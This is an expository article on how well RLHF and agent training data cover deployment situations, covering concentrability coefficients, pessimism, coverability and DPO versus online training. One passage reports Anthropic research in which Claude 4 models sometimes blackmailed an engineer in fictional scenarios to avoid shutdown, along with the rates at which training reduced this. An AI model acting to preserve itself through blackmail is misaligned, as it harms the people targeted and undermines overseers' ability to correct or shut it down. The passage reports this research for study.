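# Measuring how well preference and demonstration data cover the situations a deployed model will face

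## What it means for training data to cover a situation

In pre-training, a large language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers teach it to behave as an assistant or an agent, using examples of good behaviour and judgments about which of two answers is better. People may then give it requests and tasks that are quite different from those examples. For example, a company may train a chatbot mostly on everyday questions and find that many users want help with their medication.

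Coverage is how much of what a model will encounter or do in deployment appears in its training data. It can only be defined relative to a target (which users, which period, which model behaviour) and a measure (what counts as the same kind of situation, and how much data on each kind is enough). For example, the same dataset may cover software engineers' requests well but nurses' requests badly.

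### Where the training data come from

The standard pattern goes back to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Its training had three steps. First, a team of 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 training prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate this demonstration data. Next, the contractors ranked several model outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Finally, the fine-tuned GPT-3 answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning trained GPT-3 to score higher.

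The prompts came mostly from people trying earlier versions of the model in OpenAI's online Playground, with a cap of 200 per user. OpenAI left out prompts from customers who had built the model into products. Contractors had to write prompts for the very first models because few people sent plain instructions to GPT-3. So the data consisted mostly of what people asked earlier models through one interface, which is close to deployment traffic but not the same.

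The reward model is usually a logistic regression on differences between scores. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Reinforcement learning then maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the model from which this stage starts. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, gives one reason for the penalty that bears directly on coverage: it keeps the policy (the rule that gives each response its probability, which here is the language model itself) near the responses on which the reward model learned.

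Judgments can come from a model as well as from human raters. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels of harmfulness with a model's own, guided by around ten written principles. The model answers a prompt, criticises its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it, often several times. A new model, fine-tuned on the final versions, then produces pairs of responses. An AI judge picks the better of each pair according to a principle, and these choices train a reward model, alongside human labels for helpfulness. The principles guide the judging, but the prompts came from crowdworkers whose job was to bait a model into saying something harmful. Anthropic, which developed the method, reported in January 2026 that its model Claude now uses a much longer constitution to write conversations in which the document might matter, as well as responses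 and rankings, so some of the situations in the data are now synthetic too.

Agents need trajectories, which are records of successive actions (a shell command, a click, a call to a tool) and of what the environment returned after each. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) documents a complete open recipe from Amazon that starts with imitation and continues with seven stages of reinforcement learning. Its demonstration set holds 9.01 million examples. Coding-agent trajectories are 6.1% of the examples but 19.7% of the text the model trains on, while general tool use is 39.6% of the examples and 14.2% of that text. The share of the data that concerns a given activity therefore depends on whether one counts examples or the text used for training.

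For the general tool-use stage, the team began with 10,000 tasks in 1,000 synthetic environments and kept about 2,000, mainly by dropping tasks that the model solved reliably or never solved. The filter saves a lot of computation, but it makes the mix of tasks depend on what the model can currently learn from, regardless of what users want.

The final stage used 75,815 prompts from an older preference dataset, but not its responses or labels. The model generated new responses, and an open reward model scored them. Someone who saw the dataset in a list of training sources could easily assume that the model had learned from the dataset's responses.

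### Prompts, responses and trajectories

Prompt coverage concerns what users ask, response coverage concerns the answers a model may give to a prompt, and trajectory coverage concerns the whole sequence of situations and actions in a multi-step task. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) treats prompts as states and responses as actions, and its guarantees for the trained policy hold only under a coverage assumption. In single-turn chat the model encounters one state and acts once, but in agent work each action leads to a new state.

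A dataset can cover the prompts a model will face but not the responses. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls this response shift, where training and test prompts follow the same distribution but the responses come from another source. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a case of it in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and then paraphrased or translated the responses in its test set. Reward models that score a response by the probability the language model assigns to it, relative to a reference model, did worse than reward models with a separate scoring layer. The first type did as well or better on new domains (mathematics and code), which shows that robustness to one kind of gap does not guarantee robustness to the other. The experiments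 used six language models of roughly one to eight billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones.

A response gap can also open during training even if the prompts don't change. Zhao gives the example of raters who prefer detailed answers because the terse ones omit important qualifications. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy gradually comes to produce answers longer than any the raters saw.

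In the reverse case, the prompts are unfamiliar but the kinds of response are familiar. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, although such instructions were very rare in its fine-tuning data. Summaries and answers on other subjects were common in that data. Prompt and response are less cleanly separated here than in the paraphrasing experiment, since a summary of code also contains unusual words. The model followed instructions in languages other than English only some of the time.

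A trajectory can fall outside the training data even when the data covers the opening prompt and every correct action. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that learns to book flights from demonstrations of successful bookings. If the agent enters an invalid date, the website returns an error message that appears in no demonstration, because the experts typed valid dates. The agent is more likely to make another mistake in this unfamiliar state, so errors compound. The paper's remedy is to let the agent try its own alternative actions at each point of the expert's path and learn from the results.

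*ReTerm* (2026) addresses the same gap for agents that work in a command-line terminal. The method restores the environment in which an agent failed and has a stronger model continue from there, told only that the earlier attempt failed. It then keeps the high-quality recoveries that pass the task's tests. Recoveries most often take 9 to 16 turns, a substantial amount of work that clean demonstrations would leave out.

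### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer sorts requests into three kinds and finds these shares.

| Kind of request | Training prompts | Deployment traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 70% | 50% |
| Coding | 29% | 40% |
| Medication doses | 1% | 10% |

Medication questions are ten times as common in deployment as in training. This factor is a density ratio, the quantity on which the formal theory of coverage is based. It matters because a model's overall error rate depends on the mix of requests. Suppose, for illustration, that a model errs on 2% of everyday questions, 5% of coding questions and 40% of questions about medication doses. Its error rate is 3.25% on a test set with the training mix but 7% in deployment, where medication accounts for more than half of the errors instead of about an eighth.

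In a variant of the example, some deployed requests are of a kind absent from training. The developer can no longer correct the estimate by reweighting, because a test set with the training mix has no examples of that kind from which to measure an error rate.

The table describes only prompts. Even for the medication questions that do appear in training, one preference label gives little information about the rater's preferences. In Zhao's example, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution against brevity, or how the rater would compare two longer answers. If the model worked as an agent that looked up a patient's record, calculated a dose and entered the order, the developer could learn almost nothing from the 1% about what happens after a failed look-up.

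### Size, diversity, label quality and evaluation

People often use "coverage" loosely for several other properties of a dataset. Size is the easiest to distinguish from coverage. If the developer in the example goes from 100,000 training prompts to a million, the number about medication rises from 1,000 to 10,000. The extra examples help, but each kind of prompt keeps the same share of the data, and in the variant the missing kind still has no examples. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) draws a related distinction in its bound on a trained policy's error, which has terms for sampling finitely many prompts and responses and another for the mismatch between the data used to train the reward model and the responses the policy produces. Collecting preference data closer to the policy's own output can reduce this mismatch.

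Diversity depends only on the dataset, but coverage also depends on the situations the model will face. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two broad compilations of public language tasks, and compared each model with a baseline trained on their contractors' demonstrations. On prompts from OpenAI's own users, raters preferred the FLAN model to the baseline 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8% of the time. Both compilations were varied, but they contained little of what customers wanted, which was above all open-ended writing (generation made up 45.6% of the prompts in the reward-model dataset).

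Label quality is harder to separate from coverage in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists label noise, ambiguity in what people prefer, and distribution shift as separate problems. The best evidence that the separation matters comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The team traced the behaviour largely to a coverage gap, because nearly all the data meant to teach good conduct was ordinary chat without tools. Yet training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to misbehave in scenarios much like the test reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the team kept the same sort of scenario but used responses that reasoned openly about ethics,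 the rate fell to about 3%. Since the prompts were close to the test in both cases, the weakness of the first dataset was in its responses.

Public preference datasets rarely allow such a clean comparison. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models across several of them and notes that the datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling policies all at once. A drop in accuracy from one dataset to another therefore cannot be used to measure missing prompts.

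The coverage of an evaluation suite, meaning how well its tests represent deployment, is separate from the coverage of training data. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to the test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, had a blackmail rate close to zero but still misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Developers also deliberately remove overlap between training data and tests. Chang and colleagues removed 4,187 examples from their demonstration set in a screen for overlap with benchmarks, so that scores would not reflect memorisation. Developers have reason to want training data that resemble deployment but share no items with the tests, and a single coverage number cannot measure both.

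### When the right answer changes

The discussion so far has assumed that good answers stay good and only the mix of situations changes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution P(X) of inputs X changes but the rule P(Y | X) for the correct output Y stays the same. The increase in medication questions from 1% to 10% is an example, and *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds such shifts in real prompts over time, between groups of users and across places. Under concept shift, the rule itself changes. For example, if a regulator halves the maximum dose of a drug, the old answer to the same question becomes dangerous.

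Counting prompts cannot detect this, because the counts in training and deployment could match exactly even if every dose in the data were out of date. Preferences can shift in the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that people may want a cautious answer in a safety-critical setting but find it annoying in casual conversation. A rater in one setting therefore produces labels that are wrong for the other.

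Before deployment, a developer can only estimate the gap, because the data for the right-hand column of the table does not exist yet. The developer has to choose the categories and rely on logs from an earlier model or a guess. Responses and trajectories are even harder to predict, because they depend on a policy that training is still changing.

It is also unclear what a developer could conclude from a good measurement of coverage. Kutasov and colleagues obtained one of their best results by training on chats in which a user, not the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these chats improved the test score as much as some 85 million tokens of scenarios built to resemble the test. So a model may behave well in situations its training data seem to cover poorly, and the 15% figure shows that it may still behave badly when coverage looks good. A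 developer who learns before release that medication questions will be ten times as common as in training has a good reason to collect more of them. But if every kind of request were about as common in deployment as in training, it is much less clear that this would be a reason to trust the model's answers.

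## Concentrability: how offline reinforcement learning measures coverage

Offline reinforcement learning has the most developed theory of how much worse a model's results can get in situations that are rare in its data. The learner receives a fixed log of past decisions and has to find a good policy without trying out any decisions itself. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, stresses that the analyst has no control over how the logged actions were chosen. A hospital that wants a better treatment rule from old patient records is in this position, as is a developer with a finished set of demonstrations.

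Each entry in the log records a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The behaviour policy produced the log, and the target policy is the one whose performance matters. If the two choose different actions, they also end up in different states, so the theory has to include a way to describe which states a policy visits.

### Occupancy and the largest ratio

Occupancy is how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, write the occupancy of a policy π as

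d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the occupancies add up to one. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, theorists usually keep a separate occupancy for each step, which is just the probability of being in that state and taking that action at that point. In single-turn chat, the occupancy of a prompt and response is the prompt's share of traffic times the probability that the model gives that response.

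Write μ(s, a) for the share of the data with state s and action a. The concentrability coefficient of a policy is the largest density ratio anywhere:

C(π) = max over s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

This is the single-policy version. The all-policy version is the largest C(π) over all the policies the learner might consider, so it is small only if the data cover everything any of them could do.

The coefficient solves a problem in older theory. In *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration*, Munos (2003) pointed out that existing guarantees depended on the largest error anywhere in the learner's estimates, while common fitting methods such as linear regression minimise an average squared error. That average can be small even when the error in a rare state is huge. In *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Jiang (2019) credit Munos with the original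 definition of concentrability, which limits how much a policy can magnify such an error by visiting the rare state more often.

The example of the chatbot shows how this works. Everyday questions have a ratio of 50/70 = 0.71, coding has 40/29 = 1.38 and medication has 10/1 = 10, so C = 10 for the mix of prompts. Let e(s) be the model's error rate on requests of kind s. Then

deployment error = Σ d(s) e(s) = Σ μ(s) [d(s)/μ(s)] e(s) ≤ C Σ μ(s) e(s),

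and the last sum is the error rate on fresh examples with the training mix. So deployment error is at most ten times training error. Suppose the model gets every medication question wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is 1% on the training mix and 10% in deployment, which is exactly the limit. Under the milder error rates assumed earlier, the overall rate rose by a factor of only about 2.2.

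The maximum is therefore a worst-case figure. The average ratio over deployment traffic is 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.4 × 1.38 + 0.1 × 10, or about 1.9. This equals the average of the squared ratio over the training data. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration*, by Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, uses a quantity of this type to bound the loss from errors in estimated values. In the chatbot example, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits deployment error to √1.9 ≈ 1.4 times the root-mean-square of the error rates over the training mix. If the model errs on 1% of every kind of request, the limit is 1.4%, much closer to the true 1% than the 10% that C allows. If the same 1% training error falls entirely on medication, the limit is 13.8%, looser than the 10% from C. A developer who does not know where the errors are cannot tell which bound will be tighter.

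### What the coefficient is sensitive to

If deployment includes a kind of request that is absent from training, the ratio's denominator is zero. Liu, Wright and White (2021), in *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by convention treat C as infinite in this case. They add that C is often infinite in practice because the policies that collect data seldom try everything.

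Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple argument for why a large ratio is an obstacle when there are few enough states to track each one. They compare two worlds that are identical except in the state with the largest ratio, where every action earns +1 in one world and −1 in the other. Only an observation from that state can show which world the learner is in. If the state's share of the data is μ, the learner needs 1/μ examples on average to get one, which is at least C. With medication at 1% of the data, it takes 100 examples on average to get the first medication question. If a kind of question is absent, no amount of data from the same source helps. Steier (2025), in the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that an infinite coefficient rules out consistent improvement unless the learner can assume something more about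 the problem.

C can be infinite even when the loss is small. If legal questions make up 0.1% of deployment and none of training, C is infinite, but getting all of them wrong adds only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. Jia and colleagues therefore also define a coefficient that ignores groups of states whose combined occupancy is below the accuracy the learner needs.

C also depends on how finely the developer sorts requests into categories. Suppose half of the medication questions in deployment concern children, but only a tenth of those in training do. The ratio for medication questions about children is then 5/0.1 = 50. Merging categories can never raise C, so a coarse classification may make coverage look better than it is.

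For a single-turn model, the ratio for a prompt and response together is the ratio for the prompt times the ratio for the response given that prompt. Suppose the prompt ratio for medication questions is 10, and the target policy always answers them with a certain careful response that appears in only half of the medication examples. The response ratio is then 1 / 0.5 = 2, and the combined ratio is 10 × 2 = 20.

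### Ratios over several steps

In multi-step tasks, the ratios can multiply. Suppose an agent looks up a patient's record and finds nothing. In the log, agents searched again under a different identifier 1% of the time, and after doing so they checked the result with a pharmacist 1% of the time. A target policy that always does both follows this path with probability 1, while the path has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 in the data. The ratio is 10,000, although the policy chooses each action only 100 times as often as the logged agents did. After ten such steps, the ratio would be 10²⁰.

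Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, describe this growth with a quantity c(m), the largest ratio between the distribution of states that any sequence of policies can produce after m steps and the data distribution. They analysed a method that estimates values by working backwards repeatedly from rewards, so that an error in one round feeds into the next. Their overall coefficient,

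(1 − γ)² Σ m γᵐ⁻¹ c(m),

is a weighted average of c(m) over all future steps m = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Discounting can keep it finite if c(m) grows slowly. But if c(m) were 100ᵐ, as in the example of the agent, the sum would be infinite for any γ of 0.01 or more, and practical discount factors are far higher than that.

Whether the ratios multiply depends on the environment. Chen and Jiang prove this with a tree in which each action leads to a different branch and only the final positions (the leaves) give a reward. Every leaf gives a reward half the time, except one that does so slightly more often, and the learner has to find that leaf. With ten actions and ten steps, there are ten billion leaves. Even if the learner can choose any data distribution, the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Assuming a small all-policy coefficient therefore restricts the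 environment as well as the data.

Trading in a large market is close to the opposite extreme. An agent's small trades barely affect prices, so a log of prices shows roughly what would have happened under trades that nobody made. Liu and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee that replaces the concentrability coefficient with a term that depends on the number of actions and the size of the part of the state that the agent controls, such as its shareholding. Agent tasks on a computer lie in between, since a search command leaves the files unchanged but a deletion affects what later commands find.

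### Pessimism

All-policy coverage is a strong requirement. Chen and Jiang show that the number of examples a standard algorithm needs is proportional to the all-policy C, given a further condition on the functions the algorithm fits. Yet C may be large because of policies that nobody wants. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives the example of a choice between a good action that is common in the data and a bad one that is rare. If the good action makes up 99% of the log, the policy that always takes it has a coefficient of about 1.01. The all-policy coefficient is 100, because one possible policy always takes the bad action.

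The bad action matters because a learner can mistake it for a good one. In a case that Rashidinejad and colleagues analyse, the best action always earns 0.5, while the others earn 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If the log contains the best action 1,000 times and twenty others once each, the chance that at least one of the twenty earned 1 is 99.7%. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward will almost certainly choose one of these, and then earn 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for any dataset size from 500 upwards, there are problems in which this rule loses close to 0.3 in expected reward, even though the best action makes up over 90% of the data.

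Pessimism means lowering each estimate according to how little data supports it. Rashidinejad and colleagues subtract the penalty

b(a) = √(log(2A/δ) / (2N(a))),

where A is the number of actions, N(a) is how often action a appears in the log, and δ is the accepted probability that the bounds fail. With 21 actions and δ = 0.05, an action tried once has a penalty of about 1.83, so even a perfect record gives it a score of 1 − 1.83 = −0.83. The action tried 1,000 times has a penalty of 0.06 and a score of 0.44. The learner correctly chooses the second.

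A short proof shows that this method needs coverage of only one policy. Suppose every score is a valid lower bound on the action's true reward. The learner picks the action with the highest score, so that action's true reward is at least the best action's score. The best action's score is at most 2b below its true reward, where b is the penalty for the best action. So the learner loses at most 2b, which depends on how often the best action appears in the log. If that action makes up a share 1/C of the data, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to √(C/N), where N is the size of the log. The badly covered alternatives affect the result only through a logarithm of their number.

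Rashidinejad and colleagues extend the argument to problems with S different contexts, which resemble single-turn chat with S kinds of prompt. Ignoring logarithms, the loss is at most of order

√(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N,

where C is now the coefficient of the best policy. When the log comes entirely from an expert who always acts optimally, C = 1 and only the second term remains, so ten times the data gives a tenth of the loss. Otherwise the first term soon dominates, and ten times the data reduces the loss only by a factor of about three. The second term comes from missing mass, in this case contexts whose best action never appears in the log. They also prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

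These guarantees are relative to the policies the log covers. In the simple case without contexts, Rashidinejad and colleagues show that the pessimistic learner does nearly as well as any covered target policy, optimal or not. If every logged answer about medication is mediocre, a pessimistic learner has no way to find a good one. Liu and colleagues make the more practical objection that people use offline learning because they don't know the optimal policy, so they can hardly check that the data cover it. They also report mixed experimental results. Pessimistic methods can be too conservative and fail badly when the behaviour policy was far from optimal, and their settings are hard to tune without trying the policy out.

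Another way to be conservative is to penalise a policy for moving away from the one that produced the data. The penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its reference model has a similar effect, though learning from preferences needs its own versions of the concentrability coefficient.

### When the learner has to approximate values

The argument about the two worlds assumed that the learner can keep a separate record for each state. A language model can't do this because almost every long conversation is unique. Instead, the learner chooses a value function from a limited class of functions and fits it to predict the total future reward from a state and action. One might hope that a finite coefficient is enough if the class contains the correct function, a condition called realizability.

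Chen and Jiang conjectured that concentrability is not enough, and Foster and Krishnamurthy proved them right in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). But their proof relied on rather unnatural data. According to Jia and colleagues, the log either included states that no policy could reach or showed only the first two steps of each task. This left open whether ordinary logs of complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy would avoid the problem.

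Jia and colleagues show that they don't, at least for estimating how well a given policy would perform. If every candidate function assigns the same values to two states, and each state appears at most once in the log, the learner cannot discover that they lead to different places. The best it can do is merge them and average what happens next, weighted by how common each state is in the data. The difficulty of the estimate then depends on the concentrability coefficient of the merged model, which can be far larger than the original model's.

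In the example, the policy under evaluation moves from the first of two such states to the second and has left both by the third step. Most of the data on the pair come from the first state, so in the merged model the policy appears to stay in the pair at nearly every step, while the logged policy's chance of still being there falls by at least half with each step. After H steps, the merged coefficient is of order 2ᴴ, while the original is at most of order H³. For 50 steps, ignoring constants, these are about 10¹⁵ and 125,000. The number of examples needed also grows exponentially, even though the learner has only two candidate value functions to choose between.

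Complete trajectories can reveal which of the merged states the agent was in, because they show where it went next. Jia and colleagues remove this information by inserting many extra steps between the original ones. At each extra step, the behaviour policy has an even chance of taking an action that redraws the state at random from the data distribution. After enough of these steps, the rest of the trajectory almost certainly contains no trace of what came before, so the complete trajectory is no more informative than a set of unconnected single steps.

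These are worst cases, and a real model may distinguish the states that matter. The standard condition that restores the guarantee is Bellman completeness, which requires that updating any function in the learner's class by one step of reward and transition gives a function that is also in the class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) points out that a richer class of functions can violate this condition more severely, so a developer cannot switch to a larger model and assume that the condition now holds. Chen and Jiang show that realizability and a bounded all-policy coefficient are enough if the learner models the environment itself and its class of models contains the true one, but for an agent that uses the open web, such a class would have to be enormous.

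### Coverability

A poor coefficient may be the fault of the dataset, or it may be that no dataset could do much better. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by defining coverability as the lowest all-policy coefficient that *any* data distribution could achieve:

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, s and a of d(s, a) / μ(s, a).

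Coverability depends only on the environment and the policies under consideration, not on the dataset. It is never larger than the number of states times the number of actions, and it can be much smaller. For example, a video game's screen can show a vast number of images, but if a few hidden states determine what happens next, coverability depends on the number of hidden states. In Chen and Jiang's tree, coverability is huge because a different policy leads to each leaf, and no dataset can give every leaf a large share of the data.

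Xie and colleagues prove that, if Bellman completeness holds, low coverability lets an agent learn efficiently by exploring, even if it starts with no data and does not know which distribution would cover the environment well. The existence of a dataset with good single-policy coverage does not guarantee this, because every environment has such a dataset. A log of the best policy in action covers that policy perfectly, however hard the policy is to find.

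The same calculation applies to a developer who is unsure where a chatbot will be deployed. Suppose the public would send the mix used so far (50% everyday questions, 40% coding and 10% medication), while a hospital would send 20%, 20% and 60%. To keep every ratio at or below C, the training share of each kind must be at least its larger deployment share divided by C. The larger shares are 50%, 40% and 60%, which add up to 150%. Training shares can only add up to 100%, so C cannot be lower than 1.5. A training set with about 33% everyday questions, 27% coding and 40% medication reaches that minimum. The developer's actual training set, with 1% medication, has a coefficient of 60 if the hospital adopts the chatbot.

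## Coverage in the theory of learning from preferences

The coefficients of offline reinforcement learning assume that the log contains a reward for every action, but preference data contain only a rater's choice between two responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that choice depends only on the difference in reward, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂), so adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the model's predictions. A reward model can therefore learn only differences in reward, and the data have to cover comparisons between responses.

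### Pairs of responses

A response can be common in preference data and still be impossible to rank against some of the others. Suppose raters compared four answers to a question, but only ever saw A against B and C against D. Adding 5 to a reward model's scores for both C and D doesn't change its predictions for either pair, so no amount of such data can show whether A is better than C. If raters instead compare A with B and B with C, adding the two score differences gives the difference between A and C, even though no rater compared them directly.

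Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define a coefficient that handles both cases. Let r\* be the true reward, r a candidate that the learner might choose, and

Δ(y₁, y₂) = [r\*(x, y₁) − r\*(x, y₂)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]

the candidate's error on one comparison. The coefficient is

C = max over r of E[Δ(y₁, y₂)] / √E[Δ(y₁, y₂)²],

or zero if this is negative. In the numerator, y₁ comes from the target policy and y₂ from a fixed baseline policy. In the denominator, both come from the recorded pairs. So C is the largest possible average error on the comparisons that matter, relative to the typical error on the comparisons in the data. In the example with three answers, suppose the target policy always gives A and the baseline always gives C. If the candidate misjudges both recorded differences by 1 in the same direction, it misjudges A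 against C by 2. This is the worst case, so C = 2, even though nobody compared A with C. In the example with four answers, C is infinite.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, use a simpler coefficient, the largest density ratio for a pair:

max over x, y₁ and y₂ of [π₁(y₁|x) π₂(y₂|x)] / [μ₁(y₁|x) μ₂(y₂|x)],

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the distributions of the first and second response in the data. If the target policy gives each of two responses 20 times as often as the data do, the ratio for the pair is 400. This formula considers how common each response is, not which responses appeared together. It would miss the problem with the four answers if their order within each pair were random. Most of the theorems avoid the difficulty by assuming that both responses in a pair are independent samples from the same policy.

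### Offline and online training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It treats

β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

as the score of response y, and adjusts the policy until these scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Here π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to it. DPO works offline, from a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the policy keeps generating new responses and a reward model scores them. Both methods derive from the same objective,

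J(π) = E[r\*(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the KL divergence is the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over responses from π itself. Several papers therefore described them as equivalent.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF need different kinds of coverage. DPO needs global coverage, which means that the all-policy concentrability coefficient is at most some constant C_glo when the reference model supplies the data. For any response, some policy gives it every time, so the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Language models give every string some probability, but often a tiny one. If the reference model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response, the whole response has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and C_glo is at least 10³⁰.

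With global coverage, DPO's loss compared with the best policy is at most of order C_glo √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of its scores on responses from the reference model. Song and colleagues show that without global coverage, accurate scores on the data do not guarantee any bound on this loss. Their counterexample has three responses, of which the reference model produces only two. Suppose it produces each of these half the time, both are equally good, β = 0.1, and DPO's scores for both are too low by 0.1. The probability of each then falls from 50% to 50% × e⁻¹, or about 18%. The remaining 63% goes to the third response, which no rater saw. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because that model never produces the third response. The proof shows only that such a policy can fit the data well, not that DPO will usually arrive at it.

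Online training can rule this policy out, because it calculates the KL penalty on responses that the policy produces. Developers also usually clip or normalise the reward model's scores, which helps limit the KL divergence. Suppose the scores lie between −R and R. The trained policy does at least as well on the training objective as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. Its average score can exceed the reference model's by at most 2R, so β KL ≤ 2R, and the KL divergence is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is 20. The data then need only local coverage, a limit on the density ratios of policies within that KL divergence of the reference model. The loss has the same form as before, with a local constant no larger than C_glo.

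The local constant can still be very large, because the KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio. If a policy gives some response 10% of the time and the reference model gives it with probability of about 2 in 10 billion, the ratio is about 485 million. Its logarithm is 20, so this response adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to the KL divergence, far below the limit of 20. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that the local constant is reasonably small.

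They tested their explanation by adding the missing penalty to DPO. Their method, HyPO, uses the same fixed pairs but also samples unlabelled responses from the current policy to estimate the KL divergence. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained for general chat, HyPO scored 8.09 on the MT-Bench benchmark and DPO 7.75, but the model had scored 8.10 before either kind of training. On summarisation, HyPO's win rate remained below that of PPO, the standard online algorithm, so the penalty probably accounts for only part of the difference between offline and online training.

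### Pessimism and the KL penalty

Both guarantees require coverage of many policies, whereas pessimistic methods in offline reinforcement learning require coverage of only one. Song and colleagues point out that Zhan and colleagues achieved a guarantee of this single-policy kind for preference data, but with a computationally intractable algorithm. An earlier pessimistic method by Zhu and colleagues has a guarantee only for rewards linear in known features.

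Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, developed a more practical method. They start from overoptimization, in which a policy's scores keep rising during training while its true quality falls. This could happen because the preference data contain too little information or because the algorithm uses it badly. Evidence from offline reinforcement learning suggests the second cause, since pessimistic learners succeed on datasets where greedy ones fail.

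Their method replaces the KL penalty with one based mainly on the χ² divergence, which is the average density ratio over the policy's responses, minus one. The response with a ratio of 485 million adds only 2 to the KL divergence but about 48 million to the χ² divergence. The method changes a single line of DPO. If w is the density ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), DPO's score is β log w and the new score is β(w + log w). Suppose β = 0.1 and the data imply that one response is better than another by 1 point. If the policy gives the worse response as often as the reference model does, DPO makes the better one e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 times as common as in the reference model, while the new method makes it only about 9 times as common.

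Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples their method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy used for comparison, not every possible policy. The trained policy performs nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than the reference model. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues also show that covering one policy is not enough if preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C and C over A).

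Wu and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that a greedy approach is efficient: fit a reward model by maximum likelihood and use the best policy for it under the KL penalty, without lowering the score of poorly supported responses. That policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β), so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its density ratio relative to the reference model always lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β). The greedy policy cannot put most of its probability on a response that the reference model almost never gives, so it's enough for the data to cover the reference model.

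The two results measure success differently. Wu and colleagues compare the learned policy with the best one *after* subtracting the KL penalty, while Huang and colleagues count only the true reward. If much better responses are rare in the reference model, the policy can give them often only when β is small, and then the greedy guarantee becomes very weak. For Bradley–Terry preferences, the sufficient number of comparisons is proportional to

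(6/β) exp(2/β + 1).

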